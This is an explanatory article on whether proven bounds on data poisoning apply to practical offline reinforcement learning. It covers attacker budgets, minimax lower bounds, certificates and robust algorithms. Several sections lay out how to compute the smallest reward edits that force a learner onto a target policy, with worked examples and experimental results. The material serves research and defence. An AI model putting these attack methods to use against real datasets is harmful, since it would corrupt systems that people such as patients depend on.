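# Do proven bounds on policy degradation under data poisoning hold for practical offline reinforcement learning algorithms?

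## Offline reinforcement learning, poisoned data and three kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that learn how to act from rewards. They produce a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each situation. In the usual online form, the algorithm acts in an environment during training, observes the consequences and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the algorithm learns a policy only from a dataset recorded beforehand. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of health care, where a partly trained policy cannot be allowed to treat patients, but the treatment histories of past patients already exist.

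An offline learner relies on recorded data, so anyone who can alter the dataset can alter the policy. This tampering is called data poisoning. Because the learner has no access to the environment, it cannot test whether a recorded reward is false. Researchers have proved several theorems about the damage that an attacker with a limited budget can do. Many of them concern idealized learners, while practitioners run algorithms that use neural networks, so what a theorem implies in practice depends on its assumptions about the learner, the data and the attacker.

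### Returns, values and the trouble with unseen actions

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a policy π is its expected discounted sum of rewards,

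$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

under the true reward function, whatever the dataset contains.

A delivery cart at a junction can take a road, take a track or cut across a field. The road gives no immediate reward but leads to a bridge, and crossing the bridge gives a reward of 2 and ends the trip. The track gives a reward of 1 and ends the trip. In the field the cart sinks and gets a reward of −10. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the returns are 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for the road, 1 for the track and −10 for the field.

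Most algorithms use a value function, Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q(bridge, cross) is therefore 2 and Q(junction, road) is 1.8. Each value should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the next step, and training consists largely of shrinking the gap between the two, called the temporal-difference (TD) error. If the current estimate for the road is 1.5 while the reward and the bridge's discounted value add up to 1.8, the TD error is 0.3.

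Now suppose the cart's owner has 100 recorded tuples of state, action, reward and next state: 40 of the cart taking the road, 40 of it crossing the bridge, 20 of it taking the track and none of it driving into the field. A neural network fitted to these tuples will still output a value for the field, but the data don't constrain it. If that value happens to be 3, a policy that maximizes estimated value drives into the field. One attempt would correct the error online, but offline it remains, and in a longer problem it would also distort the estimated value of every state that leads to the junction. Levine and colleagues explain that maximization makes this worse because it favours the unseen actions whose values the network has overestimated.

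The effect is large in practice. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained two agents with the same standard algorithm on a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The first agent collected the data, and the second learned from the same data without acting. The second agent did much worse in every trial. When the second agent was instead given a million transitions from an expert, it soon chose actions the expert had never taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

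The remedy is pessimism (or conservatism), which is any method that makes a learner avoid actions the dataset does not cover. A pessimistic learner keeps, more or less strictly, to the supported policies, written Π_μ, where μ is the distribution of state-action pairs in the dataset. For the cart, these policies are taking the road, taking the track, and any random mixture of the two.

Coverage comes in degrees, and theorists measure it with the concentrability coefficient,

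$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where d^π(s, a) is how often the policy visits the pair. Counting every step of a trip equally, the road policy spends half its steps on each of two pairs that make up 40% of the dataset apiece, so its coefficient is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The track policy spends all its steps on a pair with a 20% share, which gives 5. For the field the coefficient is infinite. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that the coefficient is finite for the optimal policy, a standard condition in this literature and, in the worst case, a necessary one for matching that policy. A finite coefficient can still be enormous, though, and a theorem that multiplies its error by the coefficient may then have little content.

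Pessimism protects against missing data, but not necessarily against false data. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) prove that, with a large enough penalty, their algorithm's estimate of a policy's value does not exceed the true value. The proof assumes that the recorded rewards come from the real reward function. If an attacker has rewritten them, the estimate is at best a cautious estimate of the policy's value under the altered rewards.

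### The main families of algorithms

Practical algorithms implement pessimism in quite different ways, which is one reason a theorem about "pessimistic learners" may fit some better than others.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), developed by Kumar and colleagues, uses a value penalty that lowers the value estimates of actions the policy favours and raises those of actions in the dataset. An unseen action therefore gets a lower estimate unless the evidence for it is strong.

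Policy-constraint methods restrict the policy's actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset and takes the proposal with the highest value. BEAR (bootstrapping error reduction) keeps the policy within the range of actions in the data. TD3+BC adds an imitation term to TD3, an online algorithm.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC) fit the policy only to actions that occur in the data, giving more weight to those with better estimated outcomes. IQL also never queries the value of an unseen action during training.

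ATAC (adversarially trained actor-critic) and PSPI (pessimistic soft policy iteration) achieve pessimism by choosing, from the value functions that fit the data reasonably well, one that rates the current policy unfavourably. They then improve the policy using that estimate.

The Decision Transformer is a sequence model that predicts the next action from the recent history and a desired return, without using a value function. At run time the user specifies a high return, and the model outputs the kind of action that accompanied high returns in the dataset.

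Algorithms in theoretical papers tend to be simpler. They commonly subtract from each estimated value a penalty that grows as the state-action pair gets rarer in the data. This penalty is easy to analyse when there are few states or the environment has a linear structure, but it is hard to compute accurately for a neural network.

### What an attacker may change, and how to count it

Every tuple in the dataset has four entries, and papers differ on which ones the attacker can change. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker change only the rewards, reasoning that people often supply them and a dishonest supplier can skew them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker inspect the clean dataset and replace whole tuples with arbitrary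 ones.

An attacker who can edit only rewards can't add actions to the data, so the cart's field stays uncovered. An attacker who can replace tuples can insert one in which the cart crosses the field and earns 100. The field then counts as covered, unless the learner penalizes rarely seen actions heavily enough. This attacker can also rewrite the next state in 18 of the 40 road tuples so that the trip appears to end on the road. The average estimate for the road then falls to 22/40 × 1.8 = 0.99, just below the estimate for the track, even though every recorded reward is still genuine.

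Attackers also need a budget, since without one they could replace the dataset outright. Papers count it in three ways: the contamination fraction ε, which is the share of samples the attacker may replace; the largest change to any one sample; and the total change over all samples. Zhang and colleagues limit ε and place no limit on the size of a change. Xu and colleagues limit the largest change and the total. (Their optimization problem writes the largest-change limit in the notation for the number of changed entries, but their definition of the attacker and their theorem both use the largest change.)

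The same attack can be small by one measure and large by another. Each attack below causes a learner that averages the rewards in its data to estimate a higher reward for the track than for the road.

| Attack on the cart's 100 tuples | Share of tuples changed | Largest change | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise all 20 track rewards from 1 to 2 | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| Raise one track reward from 1 to 21 | 1% | 20 | 20 |
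| Lower all 40 bridge rewards from 2 to 1 | 40% | 1 | 40 |

The gap is wider at the scale of a real benchmark. In a dataset of a million tuples, adding 0.01 to every reward and adding 10 to a thousand rewards both change the rewards by a total of 10,000. The uniform edit has ε = 1, and the concentrated edit has ε = 0.001. A bound that holds for ε up to 0.001 covers the concentrated edit but not the uniform one, however small the change to each reward.

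Which count matters also depends on the learner. If the cart's learner takes the median reward for each action instead of the mean, the single reward of 21 has no effect, while raising all 20 track rewards still works. For changes to states and actions, the "largest change" also depends on how one scales quantities with different units, such as a joint angle and a velocity.

### Attack guarantees, minimax lower bounds and certificates

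People use the word "bound" for several kinds of statement about poisoning that have little in common. The cart example is simple enough that we can prove one of each kind.

An attack guarantee is a proof that, under a given attack, the learned policy's return is at most some value. Suppose the attacker raises all 20 track rewards to 2. In the poisoned data, the track has a return of 2 and the road 1.8, so a policy that takes the road with probability p appears to earn 2 − 0.2p. A learner with slack δ = 0.05 comes within 0.05 of the best supported policy according to the rewards in its dataset, so its p can be at most 0.25. Its true return is 1 + 0.8p, which is at most 1.2. If the attacker's target level V was 1.2, the attack provably reaches it against every learner with that slack, without any knowledge of how those learners work. But if the slack is 0.2 or more, the learner may remain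 on the road, and the cap rises to 1.8, which is what the cart would have earned without the attack.

Xu and colleagues observe that an algorithm that ignores rewards and happens to output the best policy is immune to every reward attack, so no useful cap can cover all algorithms. Their guarantee therefore covers learners with small slack. Experiments are needed to determine whether CQL or IQL has small slack when trained for a fixed number of steps on a particular dataset.

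A minimax lower bound is a proof that every learner loses at least a stated amount in some environment under some attack. Suppose a learner receives a dataset in which all 20 track tuples show a reward of 2. The track's true reward could be 2, or it could be 1 and an attacker has raised the recorded rewards. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it has to output the same policy. If that policy takes the road with probability p, it loses 0.2p if the data are clean and 0.8(1 − p) if they are poisoned. The worst-case loss is smallest at p = 0.8, where the loss is 0.16 in both cases, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss.

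That is a strong statement about learning in general, but it establishes little about any particular case. A learner that always takes the road, for example, loses only in the honest world, not in the poisoned one. Zhang and colleagues' result for environments with a linear structure has the same logical form, so it does not by itself show that a given attack harms a given algorithm on a given dataset.

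A certificate is a proof that a particular policy, trained by a fixed procedure, keeps at least a stated return, or the same action, under any attack within a budget. The learner that uses medians has a certificate in the cart example. If an attacker alters nine of the 20 track rewards, the other eleven still equal 1, and so does the median. Changing the median of the 40 bridge rewards would take even more alterations. The learner therefore keeps to the road and earns 1.8 under any attack that alters at most nine rewards, by any amount. The proof fails if the attacker can alter ten track rewards or forge even one whole tuple, because a single invented trip across the field could redirect the cart.

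Attack guarantees and certificates constrain each other. If an attack within some budget caps a learner's return at 1.2, no valid certificate for that learner at that budget can guarantee a return above 1.2. If a paper on attacks and a paper on defences appear to contradict each other, they probably count the budget differently or make different assumptions about the learner.

Papers on robust learning also prove upper bounds on a learner's error. Under such a bound, the learned policy falls short of the best one by at most some amount with high probability, and that amount grows with ε. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound of this form for a modified value-iteration algorithm. The amount is a maximum, so the damage from poisoning may be smaller. If a proof shows that the cart's learner loses at most 5 when an attacker changes 20 tuples, the actual loss could be 0.8 or zero. This kind of result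 is closest to a certificate, since both limit the loss from above. But it applies to an algorithm over random draws of the dataset, under assumptions about the environment and often with unspecified constants, so it gives no figure for a particular trained policy. It is not an attack guarantee, because it doesn't construct an attack, or a minimax lower bound, because it covers only one algorithm.

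The distinction matters when an attacker designs an attack to increase such an upper bound, for instance by inflating the TD error. A larger upper bound weakens the guarantee, but the return may not have changed. Showing that it has changed requires a further argument or a measurement.

### D4RL and the normalized score

Experiments commonly use D4RL, a collection of tasks and fixed datasets that Fu, Nachum and colleagues published in *D4RL* (2020) so that researchers could compare offline algorithms on equal terms. Xu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use it, and *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) still evaluates on its medium and medium-expert data.

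Papers on poisoning often use the same tasks, in which a simulated robot (Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d) must run forward. Each robot has several datasets, which differ in the policies that produced the data. The random datasets hold a million samples from a randomly initialized policy. For the medium datasets, Fu and colleagues trained a policy online with soft actor-critic (SAC, a standard algorithm), stopped early, and recorded a million samples from it. *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts that policy at roughly a third of expert performance. The medium-replay datasets contain all the data stored from the start of training until the policy reached the medium level. The medium-expert datasets mix equal amounts of expert and suboptimal data, two million samples in all, and the expert datasets contain only expert trajectories.

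These recipes matter for poisoning because they determine which policies the data supports. An attacker who can change only rewards has much more bad behaviour to steer a learner towards in medium-replay data than in expert data. Dataset size also matters because a contamination fraction of 1% means 10,000 altered samples in a medium dataset but only about 1,010 in HalfCheetah's medium-replay dataset, which has 101,000 samples.

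Results appear as normalized scores:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}.$$

A score of 0 matches a policy that picks actions uniformly at random, and 100 matches an expert, which for these robots is an online SAC agent. On hopper-medium, Fu and colleagues measured a raw return of 923.5 for behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. The expert's return is 3234.3 and behavioural cloning's score is 29.0, which implies a random return of about −20, so one point on Hopper equals about 32.5 units of raw return. On the same dataset, BCQ scored 54.5 and BEAR 52.1, while SAC run offline, without any pessimism, scored 0.8.

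Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. Cloning reached 111.9 on Hopper's medium-expert data, and offline SAC fell to −4.3 on HalfCheetah's medium data. The reference returns depend on the robot, not the dataset (*Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so a score of 50 means the same raw return on hopper-random as on hopper-medium-expert.

Many theorems can't be compared directly with such a score, because they bound the discounted return J, while the benchmark reports undiscounted return summed over episodes of at most 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward at step 500 is weighted by less than 1% in J but counts in full in the score. If a hopper policy trained on poisoned data runs well for a few hundred steps and then falls, it may lose most of its score while its discounted return barely changes.

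## What an attacker can prove against a known learner

An attacker can prove the most when they know exactly how a learner turns data into a policy, because they can work out the effect of a change to the data before making it. They can choose a policy, prove that the learner will output it, and bound how much the data must change to make that happen. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) did this in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* for a learner simple enough to analyse completely.

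Their learner is certainty-equivalent, meaning that it estimates a model of the environment and then computes the policy that would have the highest return if the model were exact. There are finitely many states and actions, so the model is a table. For each state-action pair, the table holds the average recorded reward and the fraction of recorded transitions that led to each next state. The learner has no pessimism, so it treats an estimate from one sample the same as an estimate from a thousand.

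The attacker can read the whole dataset and change any reward by any amount, but leaves the states and actions alone.

### An example with two actions

Suppose there is a single state. Action *a* appears 8 times with an average reward of 1.0, and action *b* appears twice with an average of 0.4. The learner picks *a*. The attacker wants *b*'s average to exceed *a*'s by 0.1, so it has to shift the difference between them by 0.7.

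Raising b's average to 1.1 takes a total change of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, while lowering a's average to 0.3 takes 8 × 0.7 = 5.6. Editing the rarer action therefore takes less total change. Because this learner uses only each action's average reward, the attacker can put the whole 1.4 on one of b's two rewards and alter only 10% of the dataset. To keep the largest single change small, an attacker would instead raise both of b's rewards by 0.35 each and lower all eight of a's by the same amount, for a total change of 3.5.

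### The general problem and why it has a solution

With several states, the value of an action also depends on rewards further along. The attacker picks a target policy π† and a margin m > 0, then solves

$$\min_{r,\,\hat R,\,Q}\ \lVert r-r^{0}\rVert_{p}$$

subject to

$$\hat R(s,a)=\frac{1}{n(s,a)}\sum_{t:\,(s_t,a_t)=(s,a)} r_t,$$

$$Q(s,a)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\Big[Q\big(s',\pi^{\dagger}(s')\big)\Big]+\hat R(s,a),$$

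$$Q\big(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)\big)\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+m\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and every } a\neq\pi^{\dagger}(s).$$

Here r⁰ is the list of recorded rewards, r is the altered list, and n(s, a) is the number of times the pair (s, a) appears. The expectation is over next states drawn from P̂, the learner's estimated transition probabilities. The norm determines how the attacker's budget is measured, which is by the total absolute change in rewards when p = 1, the largest single change when p = ∞, and the square root of the summed squared changes when p = 2.

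The equation for Q normally contains a maximum over the next action, which makes the optimization awkward. The attacker can replace that maximum with the Q value of the target policy's action, because the inequality already forces that action to be the best. All the constraints are then linear and the problem is convex, so a standard solver finds the smallest attack with that margin.

Ma and colleagues prove that a solution always exists by working backwards from action values to rewards. When the transitions are fixed, every table of action values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards. The attacker can therefore choose values that satisfy the inequality, such as m for the target action in each state and 0 for all others, and calculate the rewards that produce them. These rewards are (1 − γ)m for target actions and −γm for the rest. Limiting the size of rewards does little to stop the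 attack. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a reward of 1 for every target action and 0 for all others also works.

However, the dataset must cover every state-action pair at least once. Otherwise, the learner has no estimate for the missing pair and the attacker has no reward to overwrite. The cart's dataset doesn't meet this requirement because none of its tuples contains the field.

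When the attack succeeds, the learner outputs π†, so its return is J(π†). This is much more precise than an upper bound on the return of a whole class of learners. To push the return below a target level V, the attacker only needs a π† whose true return is below V.

### How much the attack costs

The cost depends on how far behind the target policy starts. Let Q⁰ be the action values that the learner computes from the clean data, and define

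$$\Delta(m)=\max_{s}\Big[\max_{a\ne\pi^{\dagger}(s)}Q^{0}(s,a)-Q^{0}\big(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)\big)+m\Big]_{+},$$

where the subscript + replaces a negative number with zero. For a dataset of T samples, Ma and colleagues prove that the cheapest attack r* satisfies

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta(m)\Big(\min_{s,a}n(s,a)\Big)^{1/p}\ \le\ \lVert r^{*}-r^{0}\rVert_{p}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta(m)\,T^{1/p}.$$

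The upper bound comes from an attack that raises the value of every target action by Δ/2 and lowers every other action's value by Δ/2. In every state, the target action then has a higher value than any other action by the required margin. No reward has to change by more than 1 + γ times the largest change in value.

The lower bound comes from the state where the target action is furthest behind its best rival. The attacker must move the value of one of these two actions by at least Δ/2. This requires changing some state-action pair's average reward by at least (1 − γ)Δ/2, which takes a larger overall change to the reward data when the pair appears more often.

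In the two-action example, Δ is 0.7. If the choice happens once (γ = 0), the lower and upper bounds on the total change are 0.7 and 3.5, and the true value is 1.4. For the largest change, both bounds equal the true value, 0.35. If the same choice recurs forever with γ = 0.9, the true values stay the same, but the bounds on the total widen to 0.07 and 6.65.

The gaps between the upper and lower bounds widen much further at realistic dataset sizes. With a million samples, γ = 0.99 and a rarest state-action pair that appears once, the upper bound is 199 times the lower bound for the largest change to any reward, and 199 million times the lower bound for the total change. The lower bound therefore gives a defender very little assurance. The upper bound is more useful to an attacker, who can calculate Δ from the clean data before solving for the attack and know that no single reward needs to change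 by more than Δ.

### The experiments

The smallest experiment has two states and two actions, stay and move. Staying earns 1, moving earns 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the dataset has one tuple for each of the four state-action pairs. To make the learner always move, with a margin of 1, the attack swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. This change has a 2-norm of 2, which is large given that the clean rewards have a norm of only 1.41.

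Ma and colleagues also changed these four tuples by reward shaping, a standard technique that changes rewards to speed up learning without changing the best policy. It lowered every reward by 1, a change that also has a norm of 2, and the learned policy was still to stay. Two edits of the same size had different effects, so one can infer little about the damage from the budget alone without assuming that the attacker uses it well.

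The larger experiments use two grid worlds and a simulated vehicle. In one grid, the attacker wants the learner to take a shortcut through cells that each carry a penalty of 10. In the other, the attacker wants it to walk to the farther of two goals. The table gives the size of each attack next to the size of the clean rewards, first for an attacker who minimizes the 2-norm and then for one who minimizes the total change.

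| Task | 2-norm of the change (clean rewards) | Total change (clean rewards) | Rewards altered when minimizing the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, costly shortcut | 2.64 (21.61) | 3.27 (105) | 1 |
| Grid, distant goal | 0.38 (11.09) | 1.05 (121) | 12 of 124 |
| Vehicle | 0.73 (112.94) | 5.44 (2088.57) | 10 of 400 |

All of these attacks succeeded. One of them changed only a single reward, raising the reward for one action at the goal by 3.27. In this model, the agent stays at the goal forever and can collect that reward repeatedly, so it earns more by arriving early, even through the cells that carry penalties. Whether an attack this small works can depend on small details of the learner. A learner that gives a finished episode a value of zero would ignore that reward, and the attacker would have to change others.

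The setting is a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard problem in control engineering. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the loss is quadratic, so states and actions can be continuous. The learner estimates the dynamics and loss by least squares, then computes the optimal policy, which has the form action = K × state + k.

Here the attacker's target policy must be linear and optimal for some quadratic loss under the estimated dynamics. The attack problem is hard to solve directly because the learner's own fitting step is an optimization problem inside it. Ma and colleagues therefore solve a stricter convex version, which gives a working attack but perhaps not the one that changes the data least.

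The vehicle's dataset has 400 steps of random control. After clean training, the policy drives the vehicle to the origin. After poisoning, the policy matches the target policy to the printed precision and drives the vehicle close to the point (0, 1). Nearly all of the effect is in the offset k, and the matrix K hardly changes, so the vehicle goes to a different destination but drives in much the same way. This may help explain why the attack needed such a small change to the data.

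### When the attacker can change transitions

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, let the attacker change either the rewards or the transition probabilities. Their learner receives the altered environment and computes an optimal policy for it, maximizing average reward per step. They prove that a target policy beats all others by a given margin if it beats by that margin every policy that differs from it in exactly one state. With four states and two actions, this requires 4 comparisons instead of 15. Reward attacks are again always feasible, but transition attacks may not be. For example, if every action earns the same reward in every state, changing the transitions can't make one policy better than another. In a test on a chain of four states, reward attacks worked at every margin up to 1, but transition attacks had no solution above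 0.85.

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, extended this to discounted returns and to attackers who change rewards and transitions together. The attack behind their upper bound on the cost redirects rival actions towards low-value states while that costs less than lowering their rewards, and then lowers the rewards. In their experiments, combined attacks were more cost-effective than changing only one. The joint problem is not convex in general, so a solver may miss the lowest-cost attack. The costs also measure changes to table entries rather than to samples, and changing an entry estimated from many tuples means rewriting many of them.

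### Learners that penalize rare actions

The rare action was the easiest to attack in the two-action example because the learner used the average of its two rewards without adjusting for the small sample. If the learner instead subtracts 0.5/√n from the average of an action that appears n times, action a scores 1.0 − 0.177 = 0.823 and b scores 0.4 − 0.354 = 0.046. To win by 0.1, b needs an average of about 1.28, so the attacker must change its two rewards by a total of about 1.75.

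That is 25% more than before. With a hundred times as much data in the same proportions, the penalty adds only 2.5%. The penalty also doesn't make rare actions safe. If b appeared once, with a reward of 0.4, a total change of about 1.02 would be enough, although all of it would fall on one conspicuous sample.

If b never appears in the data, no edit to the existing rewards can give it a recorded value, and a learner that excludes unseen actions will never choose it. But not every learner excludes them. If the learner assigns unseen actions a default value of 0, the attacker can make it choose b by lowering a's average to −0.1, at a cost of 8.8.

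*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that use confidence bounds, in settings where several agents learn from the same data. The attacker doesn't know the exact algorithm. It assumes only that each learner solves some game that is plausible given the data, and that the learners play a dominant strategy (one that is best whatever the others do) if there is one. The attack therefore has to raise the lower confidence bound of the target action above the upper bounds of all the alternatives. In the two-action example with intervals of ±0.5/√n, this requires a reward change of about 2.46. The extra change makes the attack work on both optimistic and pessimistic learners.

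Coverage again matters. Wu and colleagues prove that if even one combination of state, joint action and time step is missing, there are learners that the attacker can't force. They also give a sufficient number of appearances. For bounded rewards, a very small margin and episodes of H steps, it is roughly

$$n\ \ge\ (H+1)^{2}\,\ln\!\big(H\,|S|\,|A|/c\big)$$

for each combination, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and joint actions, and c is the allowed probability that the intervals are wrong. With 100 pairs of state and joint action, 10 steps and c = 0.05, that is about 1,200 appearances. With the 1,000 steps of a D4RL episode, it is about 14.5 million. An attack may well succeed with far less data, but this proof wouldn't cover it.

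With more data, the attacker also has more rewards to change, so the total change required is larger. In the single-step case, this total is at least the smallest count times a sum of the gaps that the attacker has to close, and at most the largest count times the same sum. On some datasets, it also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Where deep offline algorithms depart from the proofs

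The proof by Ma and colleagues requires a learner that plans exactly, a finite table of state-action pairs that all appear in the data, and an attacker who knows the learner and can access the whole dataset. Algorithms such as CQL and IQL don't meet the first two requirements. They may still be vulnerable, but the proof doesn't cover them.

Deep algorithms may not plan optimally, because they train for a limited number of steps and their pessimism deliberately keeps them away from some policies that look good in the data. Xu and colleagues criticize an earlier offline attack for assuming that the learner can find the globally optimal policy. The margin m provides some tolerance, because each departure from π† lowers the return in the poisoned model by at least m. A learner with slack δ in that model can therefore depart from π† at most δ/m times per trip in discounted expectation, which is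 0.2 times when δ = 0.02 and m = 0.1. A larger margin tolerates more slack, but it also requires the attacker to change the data more.

The finite table is a bigger problem. A benchmark robot has continuous states and actions, so most pairs never appear in the data. The attacker also can't set each reward estimate separately, because a model with shared parameters ties them together. Suppose a learner fits a straight line to the rewards of three actions at positions 0, 0.5 and 1. A straight line always reaches its maximum at an end, so no change to the rewards can make the middle action the unique best. The attacker can still make the learner choose either end action, which may do enough damage.

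*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The test is a convex program that searches for bounded reward parameters that make the target policy optimal by a positive margin without changing the rewards along that policy. If the program finds them, the attacker can succeed with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of training episodes. If it doesn't, at least one standard learner resists every attack whose total change grows that slowly.

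In experiments on learned linear representations of three control tasks, including HalfCheetah, the attacks produced the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the cases that the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classed as robust. However, the learners were online, and the guarantee applies to the linear representation, not the original task. These results are good evidence that the freedom of a tabular representation matters, but they don't measure how offline algorithms behave.

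Knowing the learner is also harder when it is a neural network. For the tabular learner, the attacker can write the whole training procedure as a few linear equations. A neural network's final policy depends on the initial weights and the order of the samples, even if the code is public, so the attacker has to approximate the effect of an edit, for example by training copies. Access to the data depends on the situation, not on the algorithm. Anyone can download D4RL, but few people can access a hospital's treatment records.

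## Limits that no learner can escape under corrupted data

An attack that defeats one learner might fail against a better one. The minimax lower bound by Zhang and colleagues limits how far any learner can reduce its loss when an attacker may replace a fraction ε of the tuples. The loss is the gap between the return of the best policy and that of the learned one.

### Environments with a linear structure

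The results concern linear Markov decision processes. In these environments, a known function φ describes each state-action pair by d numbers, called features, and both the expected reward and the transition probabilities are linear in the features:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\theta,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(s').$$

The learner knows φ but has to estimate θ and ψ from the data. Expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. Episodes last H steps, and the return is the undiscounted sum of the rewards in an episode.

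A finite table of states and actions is a special case. Each state-action pair gets its own feature, which equals 1 for that pair and 0 for every other, so d is the number of pairs. The cart's environment has four pairs (road, track, field and crossing the bridge), so d = 4.

### Why every learner can lose on the order of dHε

The lower bound is

$$\min_{\text{learner},\ \mu}\ \max_{\text{environment},\ \text{attack}}\big[J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)\big]=\Omega(dH\varepsilon),$$

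where π* is the best policy, π̂ is the learned one, and Ω(dHε) means at least some constant times dHε. The minimum also runs over μ, so the bound holds even if the learner can decide in advance how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset. The attacker needs to change only rewards.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 tuples covering 50 state-action pairs, and ε = 0.01. At least one pair must appear in no more than 200 tuples. The attacker may alter 1% of the dataset, or 100 tuples, which is enough to alter half of the tuples for that pair. If rewards are either 0 or 1, this can shift the pair's average reward by 0.5, which equals dε with d = 50.

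In two environments, A and B, a well-covered pair gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.25. The rare pair always gives 0 in A, but in B it gives 1 with probability 0.5 and is the best choice. About 100 of its 200 tuples in B have a reward of 1, and the attacker can change all of these rewards to 0. The learner then receives the same data in A and B. If it chooses the rare pair with probability q, it loses 0.25q per step in A and 0.25(1 − q) per step in B. Its worst-case loss is smallest at q = 0.5, where it loses 0.125 per step in both. In the proof, the agent can repeat its choice for at least about half of the episode, so the loss grows in proportion to H.

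The attack fails if the rare pair produced a reward more often than the attacker can hide within its budget. In the proof, the attack stays within budget with probability at least 1/4. This shows that every learner does badly a constant fraction of the time, which is weaker than the stated theorem that no learner succeeds with probability above 1/4.

More data doesn't help. With 10 million tuples, the attacker may alter 100,000, which is again half of the rare pair's share. A more robust average doesn't help either, because the median protected the cart's learner only while the attacker could alter fewer than half of an action's rewards.

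In ordinary robust regression, by contrast, the error need not grow with the number of features. According to Zhang and colleagues, the difference arises because the learner must estimate a separate reward for each pair, while the attacker can direct all of the corruption at one pair. If dε is 1 or more, the attacker can rewrite every tuple of the rarest pair, and no method can recover that pair's reward.

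### An algorithm for data with full coverage

To find out whether a learner can get near this limit, Zhang and colleagues analysed a robust version of least-squares value iteration, which works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step, it uses the features to predict the recorded reward plus the estimated value of the next state, with a regression method that limits the influence of a small share of arbitrarily corrupted samples. It may then subtract a penalty for poor coverage, and it picks the action with the highest result.

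The algorithm splits the dataset into H parts, one for each step of an episode, so that each regression uses fresh data. A benchmark dataset with a million tuples and episodes of 1,000 steps would provide only 1,000 tuples for each regression. The split makes the proof easier, and a practical implementation can leave it out.

Full coverage means that the data vary in every direction of the feature space. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the dataset is at least some ξ > 0. In a table, ξ is the rarest pair's share of the data, so it can't exceed 1/d. With full coverage, the algorithm needs no penalty and its loss is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

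$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma+H)^{2}H^{3}\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^{2}N}}+\frac{(\sigma+H)H^{2}}{\xi}\,\varepsilon,$$

where σ is the noise level of the rewards, N is the number of tuples and poly(d) is some polynomial in d. The left-hand term shrinks as the dataset grows. The right-hand term doesn't, because it measures the damage from poisoning. At the best possible coverage, ξ = 1/d, and with little noise, it is about dH³ε. It therefore matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H².

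For d = 50, H = 10 and ε = 0.0001, the lower bound is about 0.05 and the upper bound about 5, when the largest possible return is 10. For episodes of 1,000 steps, the two bounds differ by a factor of a million. The upper bound also gives no guarantee once ε exceeds ξ, because the attacker can then rewrite all the data in the least covered direction.

### Partial coverage and the square root of ε

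Most offline datasets leave out much of the environment. The cart's dataset contains no trip across the field, so its ξ is 0 and the bound above doesn't apply. In this case, the algorithm subtracts a penalty for poor coverage, and Zhang and colleagues compare the learned policy with any policy that the data cover. They measure coverage by

$$\kappa=\sup_{w}\frac{w^{\top}\tilde\Sigma\,w}{w^{\top}\Sigma_{\mu}\,w},$$

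where Σ̃ and Σ_μ are the averages of φφᵀ under the comparison policy and under the data. In a table, κ equals the concentrability coefficient. The part of the loss that comes from poisoning is now at most on the order of

$$\big((\sigma+H)H+H^{2}\sqrt d\big)\sqrt{d\,\kappa\,\varepsilon}.$$

This bound falls slowly as the data get cleaner. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.01% cuts it by a factor of 10, not 100.

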